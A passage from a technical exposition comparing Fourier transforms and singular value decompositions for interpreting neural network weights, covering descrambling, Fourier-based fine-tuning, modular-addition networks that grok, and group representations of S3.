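These freedoms matter in practice. Theus and colleagues wanted to average the weights of transformers trained from different starting points. Reordering neurons often wasn't enough to keep the averaged model working. When they also rotated the residual stream and matched the heads, they found paths between two GPT-2 models, and between two vision transformers, along which the loss rose little or not at all.

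When only one axis of a matrix is ordered, the one-sided transform is the right choice. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) applies it to the embedding and unembedding matrices of a recurrent network trained on modular addition.

Knowing what the axes represent can rule out a DFT, but it can't show that one fits. A language model's tokens are numbered, yet token 501 need not be related to token 500. Even when the index matters, the useful order may differ from the numerical order, as it did in Nguyen's multiplication network.

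### Measure the shift-commutation error

If both axes are ordered and have the same length n, one can measure how far a matrix M is from commuting with the cyclic shift S:

error(M) = ‖SM − MS‖ / ‖M‖,

where ‖·‖ here means the square root of the summed squared entries. It is best to subtract the constant component first, since it commutes with every shift and only makes the error look smaller. The error is 0 for a circulant matrix and can't exceed 2. For a large matrix of independent random entries with mean zero it is about √2, or 1.41. The swapped version of C also scores exactly √2, so by this measure a single swap has made it look like noise.

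The Fourier basis explains what the error measures. If M̂(k, l) is the entry that connects an input wave of frequency l to an output wave of frequency k, then

‖SM − MS‖² = Σ 4 sin²(π(k − l)/n) · |M̂(k, l)|²,

with the sum running over all k and l. Energy on the diagonal adds nothing. Energy off the diagonal adds little if the two frequencies are close together, and this can make the result misleading on a long axis. A diagonal matrix that multiplies entry j by cos(2πj/100), on an axis of length 100, moves every wave to the two neighbouring frequencies and leaves nothing on the diagonal. Its error is only 0.06.

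Averaging the squared error over all n shifts, instead of using a single step, avoids this problem. The average is exactly twice the share of energy off the Fourier diagonal. We can also compute that share without a Fourier transform. Averaging M along each of its wrapped diagonals gives the nearest circulant matrix, whose energy equals the energy on the Fourier diagonal.

The error can be large even when the order is useful. Numbering the output rows of C backwards gives an error of 2, the maximum, although the matrix is as regular as before. Repeating the measurement with one axis reversed detects this case. Zero padding also raises the error, to 0.64 on four positions and 0.15 on 32 for the kernel (1, 2, 1), even though the layer applies the same weights at every position.

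An embedding table E has only one ordered axis, so SE and ES can't both be defined. But the same measurement applies to EEᵀ, the table of dot products between token embeddings. Rotating the hidden axis doesn't change EEᵀ. If EEᵀ is circulant, Fourier waves are valid left singular vectors of E.

### Compare energy shares

The shift-commutation error shows whether a matrix treats all positions alike, but a few waves can describe a matrix well even if it treats positions differently. A more general test compares three numbers.

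1. **The Fourier share.** Transform the ordered axis, keep the k components with the most energy and divide their energy by the total. With one ordered axis, the components are rows of the transformed matrix. With two, they are single entries. Keep or drop the cosine and sine of a frequency together.
2. **The SVD share.** Divide the sum of the k largest squared singular values by the sum of all of them. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the Fourier share can't be higher than this.
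3. **The reordered share.** Shuffle the ordered axis at random, compute the Fourier share again and repeat, say, 999 times. Shuffling preserves every entry and every singular value and destroys only the order.

If the Fourier share is close to the SVD share and well above all the reordered shares, waves describe the matrix almost as compactly as possible, and they do so because of the order. If the Fourier share falls among the reordered shares, the order has no visible effect. The comparison should again leave out the constant component, because it is the same in every order.

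The test needs a reasonably long axis. Apart from the constant, two Fourier components hold all of C's energy, which matches the SVD share. But eight of the 24 possible row orders do equally well, because they only rotate or reverse the ring. The other 16 reach 50%. A random order therefore has a one in three chance of doing as well as the true one, so four rows are too few for a convincing result.

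A high Fourier share can also come from smoothness alone. If the rows of a table change gradually from one end to the other, low frequencies will hold most of its energy, even though no shift leaves the table unchanged. The shift-commutation error of EEᵀ can help distinguish smoothness from shift symmetry. If the singular values are all about equal, the SVD share is also low, so a Fourier share close to it means little.

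The comparison is most likely to mislead when someone has searched for a good order. Sorting a long list of random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 turns it into a ramp, with about 61% of its non-constant energy at frequency 1. In random order, a list of 100 such numbers would have about 2% there. If someone chooses the order by looking at the weights, the comparison is fair only if they run the same search on the shuffled copies. Nguyen's sorting by discrete logarithm is safer because the order comes from arithmetic, not from the weights.

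None of these shares can show that the network uses the components that hold the energy. Testing that requires changing the components and observing the effect on the output.

### Descrambling a spectroscopy network

A project in electron spin resonance went further and tried to construct an order for an unordered axis. DEERNet is a small network that estimates the distribution of distances between two spin labels on a molecule from a signal measured over time. Its input axis is ordered by time and its output axis by distance. In *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019) call the hidden axis between its two weight matrices "scrambled".

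They assumed that the hidden signals would become readable if someone found the right rotation. Let A = W₁X be the hidden layer's values before the nonlinear function, with one column for each training example. Amey and colleagues searched for the rotation R that minimizes

‖DRA‖²,

where D takes the second derivative along the hidden axis, so that the rotated signals are as smooth as possible. Inserting R⁻¹R after W₁ leaves the network's output unchanged.

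The rotated matrix RW₁ showed a pattern of interlocking waves. Its two-dimensional Fourier transform looked like a filter that removes high-frequency noise and the constant baseline, and converts a cubic frequency scale into a linear one. The conversion makes physical sense because the signal's frequency depends on the inverse cube of the distance. The SVD of the second matrix, after descrambling, had input directions that looked like distorted sine waves and output directions that looked like distorted Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family for approximating functions on an interval. A replica of the network built from these operations worked.

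Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, showed that the search has an exact solution. The quantity to minimize equals the trace of RᵀDᵀDR·AAᵀ. It is smallest when the direction in which the hidden signals have the most energy becomes the smoothest available wave, the next direction becomes the next smoothest wave, and so on. The solution is therefore

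R = TUᵀ,

where the columns of U are the left singular vectors of A, from largest to smallest, and the columns of T are the eigenvectors of DᵀD, from smoothest to roughest. Since D is circulant, the columns of T are Fourier waves.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the columns of U are also the left singular vectors of W₁. Then RW₁ = TΣVᵀ, which is the SVD of W₁ with the left singular vectors replaced by waves. For other inputs, U comes from an SVD of W₁K^(1/2), where K is the inputs' correlation matrix. Descrambling amounts to an SVD of the weights that also accounts for the input statistics.

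The waves along the hidden axis in the descrambled pictures come from D, and descrambling a matrix of random weights would produce them too. Descrambling can also hide an order that was already there. For example, the edge-detecting kernel (−1, 2, −1) on a ring of four responds most strongly to the alternating pattern and not at all to a constant. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, descrambling assigns the strongest response to the smoothest wave, so an alternating input seems to produce a constant output. The descrambler of a convolution in general permutes the frequencies, although Sule and colleagues describe it as a permutation of the neurons.

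Their rerun of the DEERNet analysis calls for the same caution. The share of the first matrix outside a band of low frequencies along the hidden axis was 79% for the raw weights, between 5% and 8% after three versions of the gradient search, and 1% with the exact solution. The sharper cutoff, which they regard as a clearer explanation of the layer, may only show that the exact solution is better at making this axis smooth, since the rotation was chosen to do that.

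The evidence from the time and distance axes is stronger, because it doesn't depend on an invented order. The right singular vectors of W₁ run over time. Sule and colleagues took the Fourier transform of these vectors and of the singular vectors of the physical equation DEERNet learned to invert. Both showed the same cubic streaks, with more noise in the network's version. The polynomials also appeared, without any search, in the left singular vectors of the second layer's outputs, which run over distance. The SVD produced these directions without needing an order for the hidden axis, and the known order of time and distance made them recognisable.

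### Fine-tuning with Fourier coefficients

Some fine-tuning results seem to contradict the advice against Fourier transforms on unordered axes. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task by adding an update ΔW to its weights. To save memory, the popular method LoRA keeps ΔW low-rank by restricting it to a product of two thin matrices. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Discrete Fourier Transform* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed FourierFT, which treats ΔW like an image. It picks a set of frequency pairs at random, trains one coefficient for each and computes ΔW by an inverse DFT.

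FourierFT needs very few numbers. On the language model RoBERTa Base, it trained 24,000 coefficients, against about 295,000 for LoRA, and averaged 85.0 on six language tasks, against LoRA's 85.2. Yet Gao and colleagues applied it to query and value matrices, whose axes have no natural order. (Software usually stores the coordinates of one head side by side, so neighbouring indices often share a head, but that is a weak kind of order.)

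They also replaced the Fourier basis with two alternatives, a general orthogonal basis and a basis of random Gaussian numbers, on a textual inference task (RTE) and a grammar task (CoLA):

| Task and model | Fourier | Orthogonal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, RoBERTa Base | 79.1 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| RTE, RoBERTa Large | 87.4 | 83.6 | 81.8 |
| CoLA, RoBERTa Base | 63.8 | 60.0 | 58.7 |
| CoLA, RoBERTa Large | 67.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 |

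The random basis is a poor control because its vectors are neither perpendicular nor of equal length. The orthogonal basis is a fairer control, and the Fourier basis scores 1.0 to 3.8 points higher. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Fourier basis captures the "spectral information" of ΔW. But the comparison covers only two tasks, and the table gives no spread for the other bases. The Fourier scores vary by up to 1.6 points between runs. A better control would shuffle the rows of the Fourier basis before training, which keeps its vectors orthonormal and changes only their order.

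Later work found little spectral information in ΔW. Du, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Location-Aware Cosine Adaptation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, fully fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-7B and found that the entries of ΔW closely resembled independent Gaussian noise, which has the same distribution in every orthonormal basis. They proved that, for such a matrix and an equal parameter budget, a low-rank product gives a better approximation than Fourier coefficients at random positions but a worse one than the largest Fourier coefficients. Cosine coefficients approximate such a matrix exactly as well as Fourier coefficients do.

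If RoBERTa's updates are similar, 1,000 random coefficients of a 768 × 768 matrix would hold about 0.17% of its energy on average. In that case, FourierFT must be finding a different update from the one full fine-tuning would have made, but one that works about as well.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *S2FT*, found a nearly flat spectrum in a vision transformer. They needed over 90% of the coefficients to bring the reconstruction error below 10%. They then reordered the rows and columns of a rough estimate of ΔW to place similar ones next to each other. This concentrated the energy at low frequencies, for the same reason that sorting random numbers does. On 19 image tasks, their method averaged 73.6% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for FourierFT, and trained half as many coefficients. A well-chosen order is useful for compression, but Zhang and colleagues derived theirs from the update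 itself, so the resulting waves show which rows resemble each other and don't reveal an order the network already had.

Other successors changed the basis or dropped it. *QWHA* (2025) uses the Walsh–Hadamard transform, whose basis vectors are square waves, and describes another method, SHiRA, that trains a scattered subset of the weights with no transform. The hardest to interpret is *Uni-LoRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which divides LoRA's parameters into random groups and trains one value for each group, shared by its parameters up to a fixed scale. On the same six tasks with RoBERTa Base, it averaged 85.3, against 85.0 for FourierFT with about as many trained numbers. With RoBERTa Large, it averaged 88.3, against 88.0 for FourierFT, with half as many trained numbers.

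Uni-LoRA keeps LoRA's low-rank product, so comparing it with FourierFT doesn't test the basis alone. Still, random groups of parameters compress an update at least as well as waves do, even though nobody could identify a mechanism by inspecting them. Good compression in fine-tuning requires only that some effective update can be built from the chosen components, so FourierFT's success is not evidence that the Fourier basis makes these matrices readable.

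## Modular addition networks under both decompositions

Addition modulo p works like arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. A network trained on this task receives two integers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Researchers have worked out how trained networks compute the answer, so one can check whether the components that the DFT and the SVD each find are the ones the network uses.

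### Adding by rotation

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

A Fourier transform along the embedding's token axis showed only six frequencies of any substantial size, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each of these key frequencies k arranges the integers around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding integers then becomes adding angles:

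1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them according to the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights turn these into cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

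A single frequency would give the right answer in principle, but only by a narrow margin. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and cos(2π/113), about 0.998, for the closest wrong ones. Different frequencies have different close wrong answers, so adding several frequencies widens the gap.

The waves are clearest in the product of the MLP's output weights and the unembedding, a 113 × 512 matrix that maps neurons to logits. Ten waves along its output axis, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its norm, or about 0.003% of its energy, so its rank is about 10. Each wave has a corresponding direction in neuron space. When Nanda and colleagues projected the MLP's activations onto these directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance of each projection. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a quadratic formula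 in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

To test whether the network uses these patterns to compute its answer, the team removed components and measured the loss, the error score that training minimizes. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in neuron space halved the loss, and removing those ten raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would score by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

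Similar measurements during training showed when the mechanism formed. The network memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, removing the key frequencies hurt performance more and more, even on the training pairs, so the network had begun to rely on waves for answers it had already memorized. The loss on unseen pairs hardly changed during this period, then dropped over the next few thousand epochs as weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, removed the memorization.

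### One frequency per neuron

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron adds one weight for a and one for b, squares the sum and multiplies the result by an output weight for each c. The three sets of weights are waves of the same frequency,

cos(wa + φ₁),  cos(wb + φ₂)  and  cos(wc + φ₃).

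Squaring the sum produces, among other terms, cos(w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂). If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, multiplying this term by the output wave gives a term ½cos(w(a+b−c)) with no phase, so it adds up across neurons. All the other terms keep a phase, and random phases make them largely cancel. A wider network repeats the same frequencies with new phases, which improves the cancellation. Trained networks came close to this solution. Their weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero.

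He and colleagues examined this kind of solution in a network with 512 ReLU neurons and p = 23, which they trained on all 529 pairs. Each neuron has the same input weights for both numbers, so φ₁ and φ₂ are a single phase φ. They found that:

- each neuron's input and output weights are waves of one common frequency;
- the output phase is 2φ, as Gromov's condition requires;
- all 11 frequencies occur, and the phases within each frequency's group are spread almost evenly around the circle;
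- the magnitudes are nearly the same in all neurons.

They then worked out how these neurons add up to a correct answer, replacing ReLU with a square to simplify the algebra. Up to a constant factor, one neuron contributes

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

to the logit for c. The term cos(w(a+b−c)) favours the right answer and doesn't depend on φ. The terms containing 2φ and 4φ cancel when the phases are evenly spread. The factor in front of the brackets doesn't cancel, and after summing over all frequencies it leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b (modulo p). When a and b differ, each is half as high as the true peak, so the network still picks the right answer.

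The even spread of phases also explains why the trained network still worked when some functions replaced ReLU but failed with others. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. Two neurons with phases φ and φ + 180° receive opposite inputs but have the same output wave, because the output phase is twice the input phase and doubling 180° gives a full turn. An odd function such as x³ therefore makes their contributions cancel, while an even function makes them add up.

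The transformer used five of its 56 possible frequencies, and this network used all 11. The task alone doesn't determine how many frequencies a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained with different learning rules at p = 31 by keeping or removing their strongest input frequencies, with randomly chosen frequencies as a control. One rule produced a network that relied on its strongest frequencies just as the reference network did, but relied on more of them.

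### How training arrives at waves

Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. He and colleagues showed that, while the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the others. If α is its input magnitude, β its output magnitude and D the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase, then

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D  and  dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D.

Larger magnitudes grow faster, and training moves D towards zero. In each neuron, a frequency that starts out large and well aligned therefore soon becomes much larger than the others. The random starting weights determine which frequency this is.

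This analysis takes the Fourier basis as given. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the training data. For each fixed a, a table records how often each b occurs with each answer c. With the full set of pairs, the entries are 1/p where c = a + b and zero elsewhere, so apart from its scale the table is the matrix of a cyclic shift by a places. When the weights are small, the data enter the leading terms of the gradient mainly through these tables. The Fourier waves are eigenvectors of every shift, so in the Fourier basis the training equations separate into one small system per frequency. An SVD of the tables would not single out the waves, because all the singular values of a shift are equal.

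In this account, weight decay sets a threshold, and a neuron survives only if one of its frequencies grows fast enough to overcome it. Wang and colleagues gave 10% of the training pairs random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training pairs and got none of the unseen pairs right. With moderate weight decay, it generalized and did not fit the random labels.

Wang and colleagues also ran their simplified equations alongside a real network with 50 neurons and p = 7, starting both from the same weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of them. For a different operation, bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the same reasoning predicts a basis of square waves, called the Hadamard basis, and the trained weights moved towards it. The derivation applies only to the leading terms in a particular regime,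 and they don't claim that it holds throughout training.

The evidence for single-frequency neurons is strongest in wide networks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, studied the maximum-margin solution, which has the largest gap between the right answer and the best wrong one for weights of a fixed total size. They proved that, for two inputs and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every neuron in this solution has one frequency and every frequency occurs. This threshold is 88 for p = 23, well below the 512 neurons that He and colleagues used. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, need not settle on one frequency.

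### An SVD of a recurrent network

In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Akshay Rangamani applied both decompositions to the same weights. The network was recurrent, meaning it read one token at a time and updated a hidden state, a vector of 256 numbers. It learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the input pairs. Fourier transforms of the embedding, the unembedding and the hidden states all showed the same six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54.

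Rangamani then computed the SVD of each weight matrix and counted how many terms the network needed to keep its accuracy at 100%.

| Matrix | Terms needed | Their share of the summed singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 12 | 85.4% |
| Input to hidden state | 12 | 91.4% |
| Hidden state to next hidden state | 32 | 89.4% |
| Unembedding | 12 | 95.5% |

Energy shares, which use squared singular values, would be higher. A network restricted to the omitted terms scored 0.885%, the same as guessing at random among 113 answers.

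The 12 significant singular vectors of the unembedding matrix fell into six consecutive pairs, each dominated by one of the six frequencies. When Rangamani projected the final hidden state onto these pairs, each result fitted a combination of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) with a relative error between 0.3% and 1.7%. For this matrix, the SVD recovered the waves without any information about the order of the integers.

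Because each pair had its own frequency, Rangamani could remove frequencies by deleting singular vectors. The table gives the accuracy after removing each frequency alone and after removing it together with all those above it.

| Frequency | Removed alone | Removed with those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
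| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

Any five of the six frequencies are nearly enough for full accuracy, and so are the four that remain after removing 47 and 29. This is consistent with the transformer result, where Nanda and colleagues found that removing any key frequency raised the loss. Loss rises as soon as the right answer's margin shrinks, whereas accuracy falls only once a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

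In the other three matrices, single singular vectors didn't correspond to single frequencies. The leading term of the embedding, for example, had Fourier coefficients of about 0.65 and 0.4 for the sine and cosine of frequency 47, and 0.5 for the cosine of frequency 29. Frequency 29 accounted for 30% of the energy in these three coefficients. Deleting the terms related to one frequency also weakened others, so the SVD gave precise control over frequencies only in the unembedding, and even there it depended on the training run. Other runs used six to eight frequencies, and the ranks of the embedding, input and unembedding matrices were always twice the number of frequencies, but the singular vectors of the unembedding were not always as easy to read.

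### Why singular vectors mix frequencies

Mixing is likely when several frequencies are about equally strong, and the input weights of He and colleagues' network are an extreme case. Let W have one row per neuron and one column per integer, and suppose that M_k neurons have frequency k, all with magnitude A. The row of a neuron with phase φ has the entries A cos(2πkj/p + φ). In the orthonormal Fourier basis, it has only two nonzero coefficients,

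A√(p/2) · cos φ  and  −A√(p/2) · sin φ.

The squared singular values of W are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Written in the Fourier basis, WᵀW has no entries that link different frequencies, because no neuron contains more than one. For each frequency k, it has a 2 × 2 block. The diagonal entries are A²p/2 times the sums of cos²φ and sin²φ over the M_k neurons, and the off-diagonal entries are −A²p/2 times the sum of sin φ cos φ. If the phases are evenly spread, the sums of squares are both M_k/2 and the sum of products is zero. Both directions at frequency k therefore have the squared singular value

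M_k A² p/4.

If the 512 neurons are divided equally among the 11 frequencies, M_k is about 46.5. The matrix then has 22 equal singular values of about 16.4A and one singular value of zero for the constant direction.

Equal groups are a realistic assumption for wide networks. When training starts from random weights, He and colleagues expect the groups to be approximately equal. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports nearly equal groups among 1,024 neurons trained to add modulo 15. Li, Liang and colleagues found an almost uniform distribution among 2,944 neurons trained to add four numbers modulo 47.

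With 22 equal singular values, the SVD determines only the space of vectors whose entries sum to zero, and any orthonormal basis of that space is a valid set of singular vectors. One valid vector has 1/√2 at the integer 0, −1/√2 at the integer 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its energy is spread over all 11 frequencies, from 0.3% at frequency 1 to 17% at frequency 11, so inspecting it would not reveal that the network uses waves.

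The conditions that make the network accurate also make its singular values equal, so the singular vectors reveal less about the neurons as the neurons cancel each other's errors more completely. When the sums of cos 2φ and sin 2φ over a frequency's neurons are zero, the unwanted 2φ term in the logits cancels and the frequency's two singular values are equal. Cancelling the 4φ term does the same for the output weights. If the groups of neurons are also equal, every frequency has the same influence on the answer, and the singular values of different frequencies are equal too.

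The groups in a real network differ slightly in size. If every neuron were a pure wave, a difference of one neuron would be enough to separate two frequencies, and the singular vectors would be waves again. But with such a small difference, even slight impurities can mix the two frequencies in the singular vectors. For groups of 46 and 47 neurons, the squared singular values differ by about 2%. If each neuron also contains a component at the other group's frequency, with a random phase and 5% of the neuron's magnitude, the singular vectors typically turn by about 20 degrees, even though this component has only 0.25% of the energy.

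A Fourier transform does better on this matrix only if we look for the waves in individual neurons. If we instead summarize each frequency by its total size across neurons, as Nanda and colleagues did across the coordinates of their embedding, the spectrum is flat, and it stays flat if we shuffle the integers. Each neuron's row has all its energy at one frequency, whereas after shuffling, the strongest frequency in a row would hold roughly a quarter of it. The readable description therefore uses the Fourier basis on the integer axis and leaves the neuron axis unchanged.

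The SVD is more likely to separate the frequencies when a network uses only a few and their strengths clearly differ. This may explain both the neat pairs in Rangamani's unembedding and the variation between runs, since chance differences in training could give two frequencies similar strengths. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, frequencies 14 and 41 contribute to the logits with strengths of about 44 and 45, so an SVD of the logits could easily blend them.

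An embedding's singular vectors can mix frequencies even without a near-tie, because the hidden directions for different frequencies need not be perpendicular. If the directions for frequencies 47 and 29 overlap, the singular vectors combine the two.

### Singular values before and after grokking

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tracked the singular values during training in two kinds of network that add modulo 97. They summarized each matrix by its effective rank, which equals k when the matrix has k equal nonzero singular values and is lower when a few values dominate.

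In a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, the effective rank of the input weights barely changed during grokking. It was 114.6 for the random starting weights, 115.7 when the network got 37% of the unseen pairs right, and 115.9 when it got about 95% right. It fell to 104 only much later. The calculation above predicts a flat spectrum if the neurons are spread across many frequencies, but random weights also have a nearly flat spectrum, so the singular values were not enough to distinguish this structure from random weights.

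By a Fourier measure, the neurons became more periodic before accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95%, but this also happened in every network that never generalized. Periodic weights are therefore not enough to show that a network has learned to add, and the ablations are still necessary.

In the one-layer transformer, by contrast, keeping the outputs within 10% took at least the top 27 to 53 singular directions before grokking, depending on the matrix. Afterwards, 8 to 13 were enough, which would fit four to six frequencies with two directions each. Effective rank fell most sharply about 900 steps after the network reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. Forcing the embedding to have low rank from the start stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing, so Mehendale and Chopra conclude that low rank is a sign of grokking, not its cause.

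Their results also show that measuring only accuracy can make a matrix seem simpler than it is. A fifth of the way through training, the network with one hidden layer kept 99% of its accuracy with 65 of its 128 singular directions, but it needed 122 to keep its outputs within 10% of the originals. The correct answers' logits were far enough above the others that even large changes in the logits rarely changed the network's answer.

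### An SVD of 400 checkpoints

SVD can also be applied to data collected during training. An online forum post, *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, describes a matrix of gradients from a small digit classifier, with one column per training step. On average, 92.5 of its singular values exceeded 10% of the largest. A commenter reported a similar analysis of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, using a matrix with one row for each of 400 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and one column for each of 226,825 parameters. Only five singular values passed the 10% threshold.

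The commenter was fairly sure that the largest component was memorization. It was spread over many frequencies, while the other four were concentrated on a few, and subtracting it from the model improved generalization. The other four were hard to interpret, even though the network's mechanism was known in detail. The commenter doesn't say whether they subtracted the mean of the checkpoints first. If they didn't, the first component is probably close to the average of the weights, a problem they warned about in the original experiment.

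A simple case shows why we should expect this difficulty. Suppose all five frequencies grow along the same curve g(t), so that the weights at time t are g(t) times a fixed sum of waves. The matrix of checkpoints then has rank one, and its single term contains all five frequencies. An SVD over time can separate parts of the network that change at different times, but it cannot separate frequencies that grow along the same curve.

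Later work found the same compactness and mixing. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), one component accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in the attention weights over training. This share was also fairly high in runs without weight decay, though in the grokking runs it was well above what a random walk would produce. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) examines networks trained on three arithmetic tasks at once. Two to six components were enough to rebuild a network with over 95% of its original accuracy, but removing any critical component disabled all three tasks.

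Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, found a way to interpret such directions. Xu computed an SVD over windows of 20 successive updates to the attention weights of a two-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. The leading directions were spread almost evenly over the attention heads. Xu then shifted the weights slightly along one direction and measured how much the residual stream changed for each pair (a, b). Xu averaged these changes over groups of related pairs and took a Fourier transform of the averages.

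For addition, a single frequency dominated each leading direction. The same was true for multiplication once Xu ordered the groups by discrete logarithm, but for a² + b² no single frequency was enough. So the directions that looked diffuse across the parameters had a simple Fourier description in terms of the inputs, which, unlike the parameters, have an order.

### Recovering waves from mixed singular vectors

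In these networks, the SVD finds how many dimensions a matrix uses and which subspace they span, and the Fourier basis identifies the directions the network computes with. When the subspace is small, one can combine the two. Take the 12 significant singular vectors of an embedding like Rangamani's on the token side, and let them be the columns of a matrix U. If their span consists of six frequency planes, shifting the integers by one place rotates each plane within itself by the angle 2πk/p. The 12 × 12 matrix

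B = UᵀSU,

where S is the cyclic shift, therefore has the eigenvalues e^(±2πik/p), and their angles give the six frequencies. Multiplying U by an eigenvector of B gives the corresponding wave, however thoroughly the SVD had mixed it with the others.

We can also check the magnitudes of the eigenvalues, which are all 1 only if the shift maps the span to itself. Magnitudes well below 1 show that the subspace doesn't consist of whole frequency planes. The method is uninformative for He and colleagues' network because the significant singular vectors span every direction except the constant one. B would contain all 11 frequencies whatever the weights were, so we can only establish that the network uses waves by examining individual neurons.

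## Networks that learn other groups

The Fourier waves of the previous sections suit shifts, which commute because moving two places and then three has the same effect as moving three and then two. Permutations generally don't commute. Swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the swaps in the opposite order. No ordering of the six permutations of three objects turns composition into a shift along a ring, so sorting the rows can't help as it did with Nguyen's multiplication network. A more general Fourier transform works for such groups, but some of its coefficients are small matrices instead of single numbers.

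### The six permutations of three objects

If the three objects are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, three of their six permutations rotate the triangle, by 0, 120 or 240 degrees, and the other three reflect it. The six permutations form the group S₃.

A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), where gh means applying h first and then g. It is irreducible if no change of basis splits all its matrices into smaller blocks at once. S₃ has three irreducible representations:

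- the trivial one, which is 1 for every permutation;
- the sign, which is 1 for turns and −1 for reflections;
- the standard one, the 2 × 2 matrix that turns or reflects the plane.

Each matrix entry has one value per permutation, so it is a list of six numbers. There are 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 such lists. Here r is the rotation by 120 degrees and s is the reflection that leaves the first object in place.

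| Entry | no turn | r | r² | s | rs | r²s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Standard, top left | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Standard, top right | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Standard, bottom left | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Standard, bottom right | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The six lists are perpendicular to one another, so scaling each to length one gives an orthonormal basis. The same construction works for any finite group, because the squared dimensions of its irreducible representations add up to |G|, the number of elements in the group. For shifts, every irreducible complex representation has dimension one, and the lists are the Fourier waves.

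To project a list of weights w(g) onto a representation of dimension d, one computes the d × d coefficient matrix

ŵ(ρ) = Σ w(g) ρ(g)ᵀ,

with the sum running over all g. (Complex representations need the conjugate transpose.) The energy on ρ is d/|G| times the summed squared entries of ŵ(ρ), and these energies add up to the total, as Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sequential Group Composition*.

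Suppose a neuron has weight 1 for the two permutations of three objects that leave the first object in place, and weight 0 for the other four. Its energy, the sum of its squared weights, is 2. Of this, 2/3 falls on the trivial representation, which holds the constant part of the weights, 4/3 falls on the standard representation, and none falls on the sign representation.

The four standard lists depend on the choice of axes in the plane. Rotating the axes mixes the lists but leaves their span unchanged, so only the span has a fixed meaning. In an SVD, this freedom appears as repeated singular values. Consider a |G| × |G| matrix whose entry in row g and column h depends only on gh⁻¹, the counterpart of a circulant matrix. In the group's Fourier basis, each representation of dimension d contributes d identical copies of a d × d matrix, so each singular value of that small matrix occurs d times.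 For S₃, this gives two single values and two pairs.

### Invariant networks

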